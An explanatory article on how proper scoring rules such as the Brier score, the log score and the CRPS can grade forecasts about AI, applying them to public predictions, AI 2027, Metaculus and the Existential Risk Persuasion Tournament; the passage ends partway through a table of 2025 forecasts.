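# Scoring forecasts about AI with proper scoring rules

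## How a probability forecast is scored

A probability forecast assigns a number to an uncertain event, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Once the outcome is known, a formula called a scoring rule is used to grade the forecast against it, and scores from many forecasts make up a track record. The best-known scoring rule comes from meteorology, where Glenn Brier published it in 1950. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent decades scoring forecasts about world politics. The same methods work for forecasts about artificial intelligence, such as how the next models will do on a given test or when a machine will match people across most intellectual work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI).

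A forecast must be worded precisely before anyone can score it. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, asks people to "attach explicit probabilities to well-defined outcomes in well-defined time frames". Pundits seldom do this. They describe something vivid but leave out the conditions, the date or the likelihood. Tetlock concedes that this is sensible, since the world is full of surprises and vagueness protects their reputations. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, note that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9. A forecaster whose prediction seems to have failed can also claim that the event almost happened or that it still will.

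Vague wording causes confusion outside punditry too. In March 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". The Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, describes how differently people understood the phrase. Sherman Kent of the CIA meant about 65%, a State Department official had assumed something much lower, and Kent's own colleagues gave figures from 20% to 80% when he asked them. Leaving out a date causes similar confusion, but more slowly. According to a passage from Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, quoted by Econlib (2015), people don't notice the problem because speaker and audience share a rough timeline when the forecast is made and then forget it.

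### From a vague sentence to a question

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on AI research under the headline claim that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". No outcome could prove this claim wrong, because "may" fits any probability above zero and "as soon as" gives an earliest date, whereas a forecast needs a latest one. The claim would still hold if 2027 passed without superintelligence. Headlines are not forecasts, however, and the experts behind this one may have been more exact.

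Forecasters have already worked out tests for AGI, so the same sentence, "AGI may arrive as soon as next year," could be made scorable as follows:

> Before 1 January 2028, will a developer publicly announce a single software system that can both reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges may send text, images and audio, and assemble a model car from written instructions? The question resolves yes if independent judges publish a report confirming both results before that date, and no otherwise.

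In an adversarial Turing test, judges ask hard questions to tell the machine from a person. Both tests come from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which Manifold mirrors in *When will the first general AI system be devised*; the deadline and the independent judges were added for this example. A forecaster who answers 12% has now made a claim that anyone can check on 1 January 2028. But because the question is so specific, someone who thinks of AGI as a machine that can run a company will object that a system could pass both tests without being AGI. That is a fair objection to the question, but it should be raised before the forecasts come in.

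### Why the obvious formula fails

If the forecaster says 12% and the answer turns out to be yes, that one outcome can't show whether the forecast was wrong. Tetlock and Gardner discuss a prediction market that gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down Obamacare. When the court upheld the law, a *New York Times* journalist declared the market wrong, although it had left a 25% chance of that outcome. Their book *Superforecasting* therefore calls for "lots of forecasts", as well as clear terms, timelines and numbers, in a passage quoted in Cleaning the Glass' *Predict Scoring FAQ*. A scoring rule grades each forecast, and the average score shows how good the forecasts were.

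A natural but flawed way to score forecasters is to award them the probability they gave to what happened, so an 80% forecast earns 0.8 if the answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the flaw with a forecast of whether a fair die will land on six. The true probability is one in six, or about 17%. A report of 17% earns 0.72 on average, while a report of 5% earns 0.80. By the same arithmetic, a report of 0% earns 0.83, so a forecaster who knows the exact odds gets the best average score by reporting that a six is impossible.

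Under this formula, a forecaster who believes the chance is p and reports q has an expected score of pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This expression is linear in q, rising when p is above one half and falling when p is below it, so the best report is 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. Zhang and Ding's *Scoring Rules* gives the example of a person who thinks snow is 60% likely and should announce 100%. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks an AI accident is possible but less than 50% likely should report 0%.

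A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software package, expresses propriety as a condition on a penalty S. If the outcome Y follows G, the distribution the forecaster believes in, then the expected value of S(G, Y) is no greater than that of S(F, Y) for any other report F. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) point out that forecasters who misreport their beliefs should expect a worse score, given what they believe. The notes also say that if two honest forecasters face a long run of similar events, the one whose probability is correct ends up with the better average.

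### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, averaged over questions. Lower is better. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. To see that the rule is proper, let the true chance be p and the forecast q. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − q)²; otherwise the penalty is q². The expected score is therefore

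p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) measures how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster cannot control it. The remaining term, (q − p)², is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so only an honest forecast minimizes the expected score. Even an excellent forecaster can have a mediocre score, because nobody can expect to beat 0.25 on questions that are truly 50-50.

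Many of Tetlock's publications use Brier's original version of the score, which adds the squared errors for yes and for no. It runs from 0 to 2, and a 50% forecast scores 0.5. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), a forecast of 75% for something that happens scores 0.125, twice the 0.0625 of the single-term version. Both versions are proper, but comparing scores across them can make one group of forecasters look half as good as another that is equally accurate. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) writes out the two-term sum for a 60% forecast but mistakenly prints the single-term results, 0.16 and 0.36, instead of 0.32 and 0.72.

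On either scale the units are squared probabilities, which mean little to most people. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, propose a "Brier Index", which is one minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Always forecasting 50% gives 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. They call the index strictly proper because it preserves the order of Brier scores, but a reader's comment under the post questions this, with reason. On a single question the index reduces to the naive award from the die example, which rewards exaggeration, so it is a poor way to reward one forecast. The distortion becomes slight over many independent questions, which makes the index a reasonable way to display a record.

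The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecaster gave an event probability q, and the sign is reversed so that lower is better, the penalty is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. Zhang and Ding show that the Brier and log scores both satisfy a simple condition for rewarding honesty. Let f(x) be the reward for having put probability x on the outcome. Honesty is optimal only if p·f′(p) = (1 − p)·f′(1 − p) for every p. Two solutions are f′(p) = 1 − p, which yields the Brier score up to scale, and f′(p) = 1/p, which yields the log score.

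To see how the two differ, suppose an event has a true chance of 25% and three forecasters give it 10%, 25% and 40%.

| Forecast | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Expected Brier | Log if yes | Log if no | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 | 0.2100 | 2.303 | 0.105 | 0.655 |
| 25% | 0.563 | 0.063 | 0.1875 | 1.386 | 0.288 | 0.562 |
| 40% | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.2100 | 0.916 | 0.511 | 0.612 |

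The honest forecast of 25% gets the best expected score under both rules. The other two forecasts, 10% and 40%, tie under the Brier score because it depends only on how far the forecast is from the true probability, not on the direction of the error. Under the log score, 10% is clearly worse than 40% because it is the more confident error and is penalized heavily in the quarter of cases when the event happens.

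The log and Brier scores differ greatly in how they penalize wrong forecasts near 0% or 100%. Metaculus compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. If the event happens, the 99.9% forecast lowers the log penalty by only 0.009, but if it doesn't, the penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9. The corresponding Brier penalty rises only from 0.980 to 0.998. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite log penalty, which no later forecast can offset. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) defends this apparent defect by comparing the forecaster to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play. The log score is also useful for forecasting a chain of developments, because the scores for separate forecasts of independent events add up to the score for the combined forecast.

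### Calibration, and forecasts of dates

Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events they give 70% happen. Calibration is desirable but can be easy to achieve. If 60 of 200 questions about AI resolve yes, a forecaster who knows only that such questions resolve yes 30% of the time can answer 30% to every one and be perfectly calibrated, but her answers don't help readers tell which developments to expect. A second forecaster gives 90% to 50 of the questions, of which 45 resolve yes, and 10% to the other 150, of which 15 do. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his answers show readers which developments are likely and which are not.

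The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters, giving the first 0.21 and the second 0.09. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score equals the uncertainty of the questions, minus a credit for sorting likely events from unlikely ones, plus a penalty for miscalibration. Here both forecasters have an uncertainty of 0.21 and a penalty of zero, but the second gets a sorting credit of 0.12 and the first gets none.

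Many questions about AI are about a date or a quantity, so the forecast is a probability distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) treats this distribution as a series of yes-or-no forecasts, one for every possible threshold, such as whether an event will happen by 2028 or by 2029, and adds up their Brier scores. For a date, the score is in years. A forecaster who puts all the probability on 2030 scores 3 if the event happens in 2033. If the event has not happened yet, the sum can stop at today's date.

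### How Metaculus builds its scores

Metaculus starts from the log score, with higher numbers better, and rescales it in two ways. The baseline score compares a forecast with an uninformed one, which for a yes-or-no question is 50%. Metaculus computes it for such questions as 100 × (log₂ p + 1), where p is the probability given to what happened, so a 50% forecast scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if right and −132 if wrong. Someone who believes 80% expects +28 from saying so, +21 from saying 90%, and −34 from saying 99%. The site accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, so the worst possible score is −897 instead of negative infinity.

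The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between the forecaster's log score and each of the others', so the peer scores on any question sum to zero. A high baseline score may only mean that the questions were easy. The peer score corrects for this because the others faced the same questions, but a forecaster needs little skill to get a high one if the others are weak. Metaculus divides tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's summed peer scores, which can distort the incentive to forecast honestly.

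Timing matters particularly for AI forecasts because so many of the questions have the form "Will this happen before 2030?" Such a question can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the end. Metaculus averages each score over the period the question was meant to stay open. If it averaged only up to the resolution, a forecaster could predict 99% at the start, get a high score if the event happened early, and otherwise lower the forecast to a sensible figure later. The Metaculus FAQ gives the example of an employee who sees a 20% chance of being fired this week and, failing that, a 5% chance at the end of the year. With averaging only up to the resolution, honest forecasts have an expected score of +36, while starting at 99% has an expected score of +68. Metaculus therefore counts the days after an early resolution as zeros, which changes the expected scores to +56 for honest forecasts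 and +48 for starting at 99%.

### Choosing among proper rules

Properness rules out bad formulas but leaves infinitely many others, which differ in which errors they penalize most. The scoringrules documentation gives a representation that explains these differences. Suppose a company will postpone a product if the forecast probability of a serious failure exceeds some threshold c. A needless postponement carries a penalty of c, and a release that ends in failure carries a penalty of 1 − c. The sum of these penalties over all thresholds is a proper score, and every proper rule for yes-or-no questions is such a sum with its own weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights each by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

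The choice between the Brier score and the log score depends on what the forecasts are for. When a decision depends on whether a catastrophe has a 1% or a 0.1% chance, the log score distinguishes the two forecasts, while the Brier score barely does. But the same sensitivity means that one confident miss can outweigh a hundred good forecasts under the log score. Changing the rule may well change which of two forecasters ranks higher, so whoever runs a contest should choose the rule before the questions resolve.

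*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues including Tetlock, tested how much the choice of proper rule matters in practice. The researchers trained copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, rewarding each copy with a different proper rule. Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which makes the naive award proper by dividing it by √(q² + (1 − q)²), and two rules from the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight on thresholds near 50%.

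The 8,041 questions came from news between July 2024 and January 2026, and the model was given only articles from before each forecast date. It wrote eight answers to each training question, each ending in a probability. The scoring rule scored each answer, and training made the answers that scored better than the average for the eight more likely. Turtel and colleagues held back 965 questions for the test. Of these, 28.5% resolved yes, so always forecasting 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204. Lower is better in every column of the results.

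| Rule used as reward | Brier score | Log penalty | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.1099 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.0568 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.0434 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.0538 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.0449 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.0954 |

Training under any of the rules improved the Brier score, and four of the five copies finished with similar scores. The Beta(8,8) copy did worse, with a calibration error more than twice that of the log-trained copy. In the top rows, the log-trained copy has the best log score and the Brier-trained copy has the best Brier score, but this pattern did not hold when Turtel and colleagues ran each of the two trainings three times. The log-trained models then averaged slightly better even on the Brier score, at 0.1651 against 0.1662.

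The two rules still produced different kinds of error over the repeated runs. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to split each copy's accuracy into bias (probabilities too high or too low across the board), information (movement of the forecasts with the truth) and noise (movement unrelated to the truth). The Brier-trained models had more information, while the log-trained models had less bias and less noise. Somebody who averages many forecasts might therefore prefer the Brier-trained models, because averaging removes noise anyway, while the log-trained models might better suit somebody who acts on a single forecast. The evidence covers one model and one set of questions, and the copy that generated the most text produced about seven times as much as the one that generated the least. Turtel and colleagues leave open whether human forecasters would react to the choice of rule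 in the same way, and suggest that they may react less.

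## The case for scoring claims about AI

Tetlock began scoring forecasts in the 1980s because respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, according to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). He collected predictions that he could check later and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The book covers more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. The experts typically divided 100% among three possible answers, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same.

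The experts in Tetlock's study did barely better than if they had given every answer the same chance, which he likened to a chimpanzee throwing darts. About 15% of the things they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of the things they called certain did not. A simple rule that assumed recent trends would continue did better, and statistical models did better still. Experts were hardly more accurate inside their own specialty than outside it, and the experts journalists consulted most did worse than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock argues that the media favour people who explain everything by one big idea, and that these people were overconfident. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own judgment did better.

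The programmer Dan Luu found much the same in a review of futurists, which Nuño Sempere quotes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023). Futurists who applied a few big ideas to every subject generally did badly, and poor predictors seldom examined their past errors. Sempere also quotes Tetlock's remark that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". The experts therefore had some skill over shorter periods, which the comparison with the chimpanzee does not show.

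From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a tournament to find out whether anyone could forecast world events better. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues entered as the Good Judgment Project. Their thousands of volunteers answered several hundred questions, most of which resolved within a year. The project graded the forecasts with Brier scores and called the top 2% of volunteers "superforecasters" at the end of each season. Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* that the first 58 collectively scored 0.25 on the two-term scale, against 0.37 for the other volunteers and 0.5 for always saying 50%.

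Any list of top scorers includes some lucky people. But about 70% of superforecasters kept their rank from year to year, whereas they would have been average the next year if luck were the whole explanation. Across all forecasters, scores in consecutive years had a correlation of about 0.65. But the project put superforecasters together in elite teams, which probably helped them stay ahead. It assigned training and teamwork at random among the other volunteers. A tutorial of about an hour improved accuracy by roughly 10% over the following year, and people in teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone.

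Tetlock thinks we can identify people worth listening to by their scores, but not by their fame or credentials. Scoring may also change how people argue. Harford cites work by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation.

### Claims about AI that nobody can score

Much public commentary on AI resembles the political commentary that Tetlock set out to test. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", adding that it might take ten. By 2020 researchers at Google had a system that outperformed radiologists at finding breast cancer on mammograms, but hospitals went on hiring radiologists. Hinton was therefore right if "do better" meant reading one kind of scan, but wrong if it meant doing the whole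 job. His advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if he meant the whole job.

Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects dozens of more recent claims and grades those that have come due. In 2024 Elon Musk wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." Taylor grades this "mostly false", but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. The verdict depends on what "smarter" means, and Musk gave no test for it. In 2025 he predicted digital superintelligence that year or "next year for sure", and defined it as "smarter than any human at anything". Here "at anything" could mean "at everything", which would make the claim enormous, or "at something", which a chess program achieved decades ago.

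Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". The date and the number are clear, but "the code" could mean Anthropic's code or the world's, and the share could be measured in lines or in work. Taylor grades the claim "false in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure. Her reading may well be right, but she had to choose it after the deadline. Her verdict also doesn't distinguish a near miss from a wild one, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, suggests that reading company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

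The sceptic Gary Marcus made a claim that was much easier to grade. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four tasks from a list he had agreed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor marks this correct. The list defined success in advance, although someone still had to judge each task. But Marcus gave no probability, so the result doesn't show how much confidence he deserved. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. None did, so McLau's Brier score is 0.36. Someone who had said 5% would have scored 0.0025.

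Taylor finds that most of the claims about 2025 overestimated AI, but warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect rapid progress. A collection of quotations can't correct for this selection bias, whereas everyone in a tournament gets the same questions.

### Dates without probabilities

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has graded them in public every January since. He gave each one a date in the form "no earlier than" or "by", or wrote "not in my lifetime". For example, he predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would arrive no earlier than 2048. This is far better than "soon" or "decades away", because readers can check it. But without a probability, they can't tell whether he thinks an earlier arrival has a 1% chance or a 30% chance.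 The prediction would also be counted equally wrong whether such a robot arrived in 2027 or 2047.

The same gap makes a long record hard to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether that is good depends on how confident the authors were. If they had given every forecast 60%, their Brier score, excluding partial hits, would be 0.24, slightly better than always saying 50%. If they had given every forecast 90%, it would be 0.34, much worse than always saying 50%. Authors can also raise their hit rate by making easier predictions.

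The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra supplied what these records lack in a January 2026 forecast of the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as how long humans typically take on tasks that an AI completes half the time. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives her median for the end of 2026 as 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Anyone can score such a forecast with the CRPS. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought her forecast much too low. However, the 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than the range she had forecast, and a precise question is of limited use when the measurement that settles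 it is this uncertain.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The most detailed public forecast about AI is *AI 2027* (2025), a story by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in which a fictional company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. They complain that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and fill the story with numbers. One of them, Eli Lifland, says in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to examine. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later, so they expected the real world to run somewhat behind the story.

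In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. Their pace multiplier divides a quantity's actual rate of change by the rate the scenario predicted, so 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, which gives a multiplier of about 0.2 if progress is measured in percentage points. OpenAI's annualised revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario, reaching about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

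Lifland and Kokotajlo then averaged by category, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and they did not want that subject to dominate. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In July they revised the overall figure to about 75%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put it at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), after dropping some older predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025.

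The multiplier is not a proper score, because it contains no probabilities. An author who was certain of the story and one who gave it a 10% chance would both get 65%. It also fails if a sceptic predicts no change and some change occurs, because the calculation then divides by zero. The graders also chose the categories and weights when they could already see the results. The multiplier is more useful for updating a forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from full coding automation to superintelligence would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

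Even the baseline can be uncertain. METR's 80% time horizon for coding was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, one of the graders explained that they had also set too high a value for how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025. The real value at the end of 2025 was about what they had thought it was at the start, so AI's contribution seemed not to have grown when measured from the original baseline, even though it had.

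### A harsher verdict from other data

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the *AI 2027* scenario with company data on AI's performance in real work, including OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in the scenario were 111 times those measured inside OpenAI and 114 times those measured inside Google. A forecast that is 100 times too high seems impossible to reconcile with one running at 65% or 75% of the right pace.

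Most of the gap comes from the choice of tasks. Naam also estimated time horizons for the same models from their benchmark results, and these were 33 times as long as the horizons inside OpenAI. The scenario's horizon was 111 times as long as those inside OpenAI, but only about 3.4 times as long as the benchmark-based estimate. METR's original chart had task lengths doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, a factor of 3.4 is about seven months of progress. A world moving at 65% of the predicted pace would also have fallen seven months behind in the 20 months after the scenario came out. The match is rough, partly because the doublings speed up in the scenario, but it shows that the two verdicts are compatible.

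Naam says benchmarks differ from real work because their designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. METR's November update supports him. According to Newsroom America, METR found continued exponential gains on some abilities but weaker performance on tasks that need judgment, and its staff did not consider any of the evaluations designed by AI models useful.

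The required success rate matters as well. Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI. Yet Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. Someone who needs reliable work will prefer the 80% horizon, while someone who can easily check the work and discard failures may learn more from a horizon near 50%.

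Comparisons of pace are also more reliable than comparisons of level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size is far too small to explain a factor of 33. Naam also compares pace, claiming that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario predicts. If that continues, the authors' verdict will look too generous, but four months at one company is a short record.

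A third measure gave the opposite result in the same month. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They also reported that even their most aggressive model-based forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%. Because the forecast was a probability, it can be scored. If METR's estimate is right, its Brier score is at least 0.92 and its log penalty at least 3.2. However, METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so the question has no firm resolution yet.

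### Precise questions that miss the point

The main objection to scoring is that a question narrow enough to resolve may miss what people care about, as the AGI question with the model car showed. Sempere, a forecaster, reports that his colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". If forecasters leave the term loose, they answer different questions, but defining it takes great effort. Taylor's collection includes a bet by the programmer Victor Taelin that defined AGI as an algorithm able to prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he can. This definition is clear, but a system could meet it and still be unable to book a flight.

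Good criteria also take a lot of work to write. Sempere's group wanted to ask about "leading labs" without listing today's companies, because a newcomer might overtake them. They counted any lab that had, within the past two years, done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. Applying this definition requires someone to keep track of the largest runs, and Lifland and Kokotajlo could only guess at these when they graded their own predictions. Automation is even harder to define. Sempere points out that a portable music player gives people a different way to hear music without automating a concert hall. A question about the share of existing jobs that machines perform could miss this kind of change entirely.

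Questions that are easy to resolve can be less useful. One of the first questions in Metaculus' AI progress tournament was how many papers about natural language processing would appear online between 2021 and 2030. The papers are easy to count, but Sempere doubts that such questions matter for any decision. He would rather ask whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, though he admits that this might make a worse forecasting question.

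Sempere's partial answer is to replace a single imperfect question with several overlapping ones and combine the answers into an index. The idea comes from *Future Indices*, a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. For AGI, the questions might include whether AI can pass the two-hour Turing test with the model car, whether it can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, chasing up missing receipts as a competent manager would, and whether it can replace people in most jobs for less than they cost. A forecaster who gives these probabilities of 12%, 40% and 3% by 2028 provides far more information than one who gives "AGI" 12%, and each forecast can receive its own Brier score.

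A bundle of questions can also show where people disagree. Epoch AI, reviewing forecasts of AI progress in 2025, points out that people may expect AGI late because they expect slow gains on benchmarks, or because they think benchmark scores are weak evidence about AGI. People in the second group could agree with an optimist on every benchmark question and differ only on questions about real work.

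Bundles take more work to write, and Sempere finds that sets of very similar questions can be dull to forecast. The answers also tend to be correlated, so ten questions about AGI provide much less evidence about a forecaster than ten unrelated ones. Weights affect the result too. The average for *AI 2027* rose from about 65% to 84% when the same predictions were counted differently, so whoever builds an index should publish the weights along with the questions. Sempere thinks some concepts, such as "disempowering humanity", would remain very ambiguous however many questions were included.

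## What the scored record of AI forecasts shows, and what it cannot show

Doubters accept that people can score forecasts about AI, but deny that anyone can use the scores to decide whom to believe. Few AI questions have resolved, and most of those covered only a few years. A forecaster who predicted next year's test results well may have no special knowledge of whether advanced AI will be safe.

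Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, adds that the good records are for forecasts of AI capabilities, which people could make by extending the trend lines on graphs. Nardo argues that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI goes, and that these have no such lines. The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents, but he also expected far more AI propaganda than appeared and an internet split along ideological lines. One person's story without probabilities is weak evidence, but larger records exist.

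### The Metaculus dispute

In March 2023 an analyst reported that the Metaculus community averaged a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions. The analyst called this close to random, since always saying 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus replied that the figure came from a small subset of its AI questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, the community had scored 0.207, and a forecast that gave more weight to people with good records had scored 0.182. On 88 questions about dates and quantities, the community's CRPS was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the permitted range.

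Metaculus was right to use the larger sample, and to say that the community's Brier score of 0.207 is better than guessing, since picking probabilities at random would average 0.33. Its staff also simulated the 64 outcomes assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right. The score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations, so the questions may simply have been hard.

But always forecasting 50% is easy to beat. In the analyst's sample, 36.5% of the questions resolved yes, so forecasting 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232. The analyst was therefore right that the community had added only a little on yes-or-no questions. The community had added much more on dates and quantities, and Metaculus put the probability that luck explained the result at under 0.1%.

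Open Philanthropy, a funder that had commissioned AI questions from Metaculus in 2019, published a review of them in the same year as the dispute. By then 69 of the 111 questions had resolved. The forecasts were neither too high nor too low overall, but they were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. Their average log score was 0.70, narrowly better than the 0 that an even spread of probability would score. The average for all of the site's questions about dates and quantities was 2.17.

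### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, and whether accurate short-term forecasters held particular views about human extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

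Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the Brier penalties are 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, and the log penalties are 3.8 and 2.5. On three language model tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while the experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Across all four measures, the superforecasters averaged 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

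Over all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, despite the experts' lead in those four results. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Experts also expected more progress in green technology than superforecasters did, which made them less accurate there. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. So the experts' lead on AI may partly reflect a tendency among specialists to expect fast progress in their own field, an expectation that happened to be right for AI.

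Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. Large differences in skill were still visible in the tournament's scores, with a sample of educated members of the public scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

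The doubters' best evidence is that forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risks, so nobody can use these scores to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. The result is weaker evidence that accuracy and those beliefs are unrelated, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, which pulls correlations towards zero. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

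### Forecasts since 2025

AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 people who answered were mostly followers on X and newsletter subscribers, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual outcomes.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
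|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
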